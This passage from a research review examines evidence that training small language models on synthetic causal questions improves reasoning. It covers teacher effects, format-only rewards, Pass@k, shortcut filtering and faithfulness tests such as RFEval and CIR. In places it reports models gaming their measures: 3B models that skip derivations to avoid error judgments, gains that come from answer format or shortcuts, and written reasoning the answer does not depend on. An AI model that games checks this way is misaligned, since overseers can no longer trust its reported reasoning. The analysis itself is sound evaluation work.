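UniCo's training texts came from three larger models: Qwen3-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-27B. Besides causal reasoning, the small models may therefore have learned good general habits from the larger ones, such as setting out a calculation carefully.

The two trained Qwen3 models averaged above 68 on the seven outside benchmarks, higher than two of their teachers, Qwen3-32B (63.9) and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct (64.1). But they learned mainly from solutions that UniCo's solver had accepted, which would be better on average than a teacher's ordinary attempts. The paper's comparison of outside scores does not include the third teacher, which belongs to a newer generation.

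Another possible explanation is that training on the teachers' solutions, which could be up to 8,192 tokens (fragments of text) long, restored some of the lengthy reasoning that the Qwen3 models could already produce. These models have a mode in which they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but Dai and colleagues switched it off to save computation, both before and after training. Testing the untrained models with this mode on would show how much of the gain remains.

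To measure the teachers' contribution, researchers could have the same three models solve ordinary mathematics problems, filter those solutions in the same way, and train the small models on them. A larger gain from UniCo than from this training would be better evidence that causal questions help. CauGym and CDCR only partly substitute for this control because they are also causal datasets.

### A comparison from outside causality

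*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (March 2026) used controls that the causal studies lack. Its training questions come from rules and templates, without a language model. Some ask about invented people, such as the nephew of a friend of someone with a certain hobby. Others are arithmetic stories, family trees, or puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. For each kind, the researchers trained models with GRPO on 10,000 questions. They tested the models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, most of which use real facts from Wikipedia. The prompt always contained the necessary facts, mixed with irrelevant ones.

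Every kind of training data helped. The F1 scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by 56 to 131% of their original values after it was trained on the invented people. These tests kept their own questions and wording, so they are more independent than CauSim's converted programs.

The researchers also checked whether the models had learned only to format their answers correctly. They trained another set of models with a reward for putting the answer between the required markers, whether or not it was right. For the arithmetic stories, they compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the generator's solutions. The table gives F1 on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia passages. The scores before training and after format training each have a standard error of about 2 points.

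| Model | Before training | Format reward only | SFT on arithmetic | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 58 | 67 |

Format explains little of the smaller model's 12-point gain from reinforcement learning. But the format reward alone produced 5 points of the larger model's roughly 7-point gain, so the researchers' conclusion that this reward does not help Qwen3 models is too strong.

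On new arithmetic stories from the training generator, the smaller model did better after SFT (77% correct) than after reinforcement learning (65%). On HotpotQA it did better after reinforcement learning, so a test using only the training generator would have favored SFT, the method that transferred less.

This SFT result is compatible with UniCo's success. The arithmetic solutions came from a program and probably followed a few fixed patterns, while UniCo's solutions came from three language models and covered 18 types of question.

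The format control matters most for CauSim. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller relative of CauSim's main model, rose from 2 to 43 on HotpotQA when the researchers rewarded only the format. Astorga and colleagues report no such control, and their untrained model scored only 1 to 6.5% on the three networks. It scored 65% on abduction, so it could often produce a readable answer, but the other question types require different lists of variables. Training the same model only to give answers in the required form would show how much of the later gain comes from causal reasoning.

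The multi-hop reasoning results make it more plausible that training in invented worlds can help models with real text. However, multi-hop reasoning involves combining stated facts, which does not require a model to work out what would change after an intervention. The researchers leave causal reasoning to future work.

### Decisions with real consequences

Neither CauSim nor UniCo has been tested against the recorded results of a real intervention. The benchmarks closest to everyday life, BBEH and Com², use written scenarios. In the others, the correct answer follows from a program, a set of formal rules or stated probabilities.

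Many of these tests also give the model all the information it needs, but an analyst usually has to estimate the probabilities from incomplete data and decide whether the data can answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of work. Each case contains data generated from a hidden SCM and a story set in a real field. A model usually has to write code to analyze imperfect observations, and the benchmark also tests whether it can express uncertainty and decline to answer. The data are still synthetic, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the simulated world resembles a real one.

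An easy next step would be to test UniCo's models on CauSim's questions and CauSim's models on UniCo's, keeping each team's format and scoring rule. Neither paper includes this comparison.

Randomized experiments would be a harder test. Both before and after simulator training, researchers could describe each experiment's setting and treatments to the model, ask which treatment would work better, and compare its answers with the results. The experiments would need to be published after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model might have seen the results in training. This would test decisions about interventions but not individual counterfactuals.

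## What reasoning traces and shortcut tests show

A model can score higher on causal questions because it has learned a better procedure or because it has found a shortcut to the same answers. Benchmark scores cannot show which happened, even when another team wrote the benchmark. Better evidence comes from the model's written solutions, repeated attempts at the same question, and experiments that alter the reasoning.

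### How the written solutions changed

Lu and colleagues compared solutions from before and after RLVR. Most of the work in their questions is summing out variables, also called marginalization. Take a chain of yes-or-no variables, a → b → c → d, in which

- a is 1 with probability 0.4
- b is 1 with probability 0.9 if a is 1, and 0.4 if a is 0
- c is 1 with probability 0.7 if b is 1, and 0.2 if b is 0
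- d is 1 with probability 0.8 if c is 1, and 0.1 if c is 0

The incremental method, which RLCausal's solver also uses, removes one variable at a time:

P(b = 1) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

P(c = 1) = 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.50

P(d = 1) = 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.45

The brute-force method sums over all eight combinations of a, b and c at once, where each term is a product of four probabilities. It gives the same answer as the incremental method but scales badly. For a chain of ten variables, it needs 512 products of ten numbers each, while the incremental method needs nine sums of two products.

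OpenAI's o4-mini classified the strategy used in 80 solutions per level of the causal ladder. After RLVR, the 7B and 32B models used the incremental method more often, especially on questions with many relevant variables. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so it did not directly favor any method. Lu and colleagues suggest that brute force earned the reward less often because its long sums offer more chances for mistakes.

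The judge also looked for derivation errors in the same solutions. These include misusing a probability rule and making a false assumption, such as treating an intervention as an observation or treating two connected variables as independent. For example, if b and c were both exact copies of a, the probability that both are 1 would be 0.4, but a model that multiplied their separate probabilities would get 0.16. Larger models made far fewer derivation errors, and RLVR reduced them further. Solutions with such an error usually ended in a wrong answer.

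The 3B models changed in the opposite direction. Before training, they tried to sum out variables but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, they often stated an answer without any calculation. The judge could mark a solution without a derivation as "not applicable", so models of this size could make fewer derivation errors by skipping the derivation, without reasoning any better.

The evidence that strategies changed is stronger than the evidence that errors fell. When the paper's first author checked a sample by hand, he agreed with o4-mini on 37 of 40 strategies but only 25 of 30 error judgments. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement on errors could be as low as two thirds.

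A correct answer can also hide faulty steps. In one solution in the paper, the model multiplies 0.22 by 0.51 and gets 0.1112 instead of 0.1122, but the mistake disappears when it rounds to two decimal places. The same solution replaces an intervention with an observation, which is harmless only because nothing in that graph causes the variable being intervened on. The solution doesn't show whether the model noticed this.

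The traces give a clearer negative result for counterfactuals. In the solutions they read, Lu and colleagues saw no attempt to build a twin network or infer the noise, before or after RLVR. The models' correct answers therefore probably came from simpler calculations, which are enough to answer most of the unfiltered set.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

Giving a model several attempts at each problem helps show whether training lets it solve new problems or makes it solve familiar ones more often. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If training raises Pass@1 but not Pass@k, the model has mostly become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

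Astorga and colleagues report both measures for their 3B model on outside causal systems, along with majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several attempts. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4.0 → 15.5 | 22.0 → 23.5 | 11.0 → 16.5 |
| Cancer | 6.5 → 11.5 | 30.0 → 31.5 | 10.0 → 13.0 |
| Survey | 1.0 → 5.5 | 13.5 → 14.5 | 2.5 → 5.5 |
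| GSM8K programs | 33.1 → 39.6 | 59.5 → 62.3 | 46.1 → 46.9 |

On Asia, the number of questions the model solved on the first attempt rose from 8 to 31 out of 200, but the number it solved at least once in k attempts rose only from 44 to 47. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be in reliability.

The paper does not state k, but the Survey scores allow a rough estimate. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a model needs at least 14 attempts per question to solve 13.5% of the questions. However, that 1% is only two correct answers out of 200, so the real k could be smaller.

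On the GSM8K programs, voting over many attempts removed most of the advantage of training. Training raised the score by 6.5 points when each model made one attempt, but by only 0.8 points when both used voting. The untrained model with voting also scored higher than the trained model with one attempt, 46.1% to 39.6%. Training still has a practical benefit because it improves single attempts, which take less compute than voting.

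Pass@k can make the untrained model look more capable than it is. On the Cancer network's intervention questions, a single random guess is right about 6% of the time, so ten random guesses would include the right answer almost half the time. An occasional success is therefore poor evidence that the model could work out the answer. The two models could also have similar totals but solve different questions, if the trained model solved some that the untrained one never did and lost others.

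The stroke-scale experiment gave a different result. On systems with nine variables, the largest size for which the paper reports Pass@k, Pass@k was 43% for the model trained on the small set of questions and 66% for the one trained on the large set. Pass@1 was 19.1% for the first model and 37.8% for the second. Training on more questions about the scoring sheet thus let the second model solve some that the first missed in every attempt.

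But both models in this comparison were trained, so it doesn't show how either compares with the untrained one. Training on a few solutions can make a model's attempts more alike, which would lower Pass@k. If this happened to the model with less data, it could explain part of the 23-point gap. Both models also trained on the scoring sheet itself, whereas the model in the table had never trained on the systems in its tests.

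The most useful comparison would be Pass@k on new CauSim programs with eight to ten variables, measured before and after training. Guessing every value in a program of that size almost never works, so a large rise would be good evidence that the trained model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### The effect of shortcuts on training

Training without UniCo's shortcut filter lowered accuracy on UniCo's own test by 1.7 points. Dai and colleagues conclude that data with many shortcuts makes it harder for a model to learn the intended methods.

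The effect is small and has another possible explanation. The filtered training data resembled the test questions more closely because both came from the same filtered generator. The filter also leaves a known shortcut in more than a third of the intervention and counterfactual questions, so training with no shortcut questions might make a larger difference.

Another way to look for shortcuts is to score each question type separately. For each type, the table shows the share of questions with a known shortcut after filtering and Qwen3-8B's accuracy before and after training on UniCo.

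| Question type | Known shortcut | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural indirect effect | 90.1% | 7.1 | 42.7 | 35.6 |
| Natural direct effect | 88.8% | 13.2 | 50.7 | 37.5 |
| Average treatment effect | 39.2% | 29.9 | 62.8 | 32.9 |
| Effect on the treated | 36.8% | 20.9 | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| Conditional treatment effect | 36.0% | 16.5 | 45.1 | 28.6 |
| Counterfactual probability | 26.6% | 20.6 | 34.7 | 14.1 |
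| Probability of sufficiency | 0% | 21.6 | 40.4 | 18.8 |
| Probability of necessity | 0% | 18.5 | 36.9 | 18.4 |

The model gained 18 points on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, where no question has a known shortcut. It gained about twice as much on the two natural effects, where almost every question has one. Shortcuts may therefore account for part of UniCo's gains, but they can't easily account for the 18 points, so the model must also have learned something else.

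The pattern is only suggestive, because the question types differ in more than their shortcuts. Questions with a shortcut often need less arithmetic even when a model uses the full method. A fairer test would compare the trained model's scores on questions with and without shortcuts within each type.

### Whether the reasoning leads to the answer

A model may write a sound derivation after it has in effect settled on an answer. RFEval, a benchmark that Han, Lee and Do published in 2026, tests for this by interfering with the reasoning. Dai and colleagues used it on 3,114 questions about medicine, law and tables. A model's response to a question counts as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

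1. In the original response, the steps take a consistent position that leads to the final answer.
2. The same is true of the response after the interference.
3. The interference changes the model's reasoning or its answer.

The score is the percentage of questions that meet all three. Averaged over three models and three subjects, training on UniCo raised it by 20.2 points. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the share of responses that failed the second condition:

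| Subject | Faithful | Inconsistent after the interference |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 → 94.6 | 64.1 → 3.0 |
| Law | 75.0 → 87.1 | 20.3 → 8.9 |
| Tables | 77.0 → 92.3 | 15.9 → 4.2 |

In medicine, this kind of failure fell by 61 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 63-point gain. The untrained model failed in this way three to four times as often in medicine as in the other subjects, so something particular to the medical questions may have caused much of the problem. A fairly simple change in how the model continues an altered argument may have fixed it.

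None of the three conditions requires a correct answer, so a model can pass by reasoning consistently from a planted mistake to a wrong medical conclusion. RFEval measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning. This is useful for checking a model's work, but passing does not mean that the model gives better medical advice.

Another language model, Gemini-3-flash, judged the position of each reasoning step. UniCo's training teaches small models to imitate solutions by larger models, which may state their conclusions more explicitly. If explicit writing is easier for the judge to interpret, the score could rise even if the answers don't depend on the reasoning any more than before. Checking the judge's decisions by hand, on responses from before and after training, can reveal such a bias.

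Dai and colleagues conclude that training on causal questions gives models a "causal mindset" for general reasoning. Training on the two other datasets they tested, CauGym and CDCR, also improved faithfulness on average, though less consistently. Those datasets are causal too, so the comparison can't show whether the causal content matters.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that other content can have a similar effect. They used RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles, and measured two properties of the reasoning.

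**Causal importance of reasoning (CIR)** tests whether the model needs its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to its original final answer. They then calculate

CIR = (1 / T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, its CIR is zero.

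**Sufficiency of reasoning (SR)** tests whether someone else could use the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini's two answers match and 0 otherwise.

RLVR made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The team also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better.

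The 3B models in RLCausal fit this pattern, since they stopped calculating when it did not help. The 7B model probably did need its written steps, because when three or more variables mattered, it far outscored the SFT model that answered immediately. The two models also differed in training method, so measuring CIR on RLCausal's models would test this more directly.

One remedy was to have the model imitate another model's reasoning before RLVR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures were near zero, fine-tuned the model on reasoning by o3-mini with the final answers left out, and then applied RLVR. With 64 fine-tuning examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without them. The tasks involved matrices, binary numbers and logic puzzles rather than causal questions.

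UniCo's models also learned from worked solutions by stronger models, so the same kind of imitation could explain much of their gain on RFEval. The two studies use different measures, so their results can't be compared directly. As with UniCo's benchmark scores, a control model trained on solutions to ordinary mathematics problems would help test whether imitation explains the gain.

Another remedy is to reward the reasoning itself. Adding either CIR or SR to the reward usually raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A simulator makes a third approach possible, because running the program also produces every intermediate value, which a verifier could compare with the written steps.

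### Answering causal questions and learning mechanisms

A language model can reason its way to the right answer without relying on a causal model. Astorga and colleagues therefore distinguish answering causal questions well from having learned causal mechanisms, which are separate rules that each stay the same when another is changed. They claim only that their models answer causal questions well, not that the models contain anything like an SCM.

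Because CauSim's prompts state the rules, a model that used them as mechanisms would simulate the system while answering, with different internal states representing different variables. An **interchange intervention** can test for this by copying an internal state from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another.

Take the version of the small program with two hidden inputs, y = floor((u + w) / x), and suppose that some internal state seems to hold the sum u + w. A researcher runs the model on two questions:

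| | u | w | x | Sum | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher then runs the first question again, but replaces that state with the corresponding state from the second. If the state stands for the sum, the model should divide 1 by 2, round down and answer 0, which is wrong for both questions. An answer of 1 would suggest that the state holds the second question's result instead of the sum. If the answer stays at 2, the model probably does not use the state for this calculation. One pair of questions could give the predicted answer by chance, so the test needs many pairs.

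Astorga and colleagues also suggest mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a particular internal state. As precedents for the two methods, they cite 2021 work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger and colleagues and a 2020 study in which Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to investigate gender bias in language models. Astorga and colleagues leave both tests of their own models to future work.

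Written reasoning complicates these tests because a model can write down an intermediate value and read it back later. Researchers could make the same swap in the text by stopping the model after it writes that u + w is 4, changing the 4 to 1, and letting it continue. An answer of 0 would mean that the model used the written sum. An answer of 2 could mean that it ignored the sum or corrected the change, so somebody would have to read those solutions. This resembles RFEval's method, but the simulator would give the exact answer that should follow from each change, so the test would not need an AI judge to recognize it.
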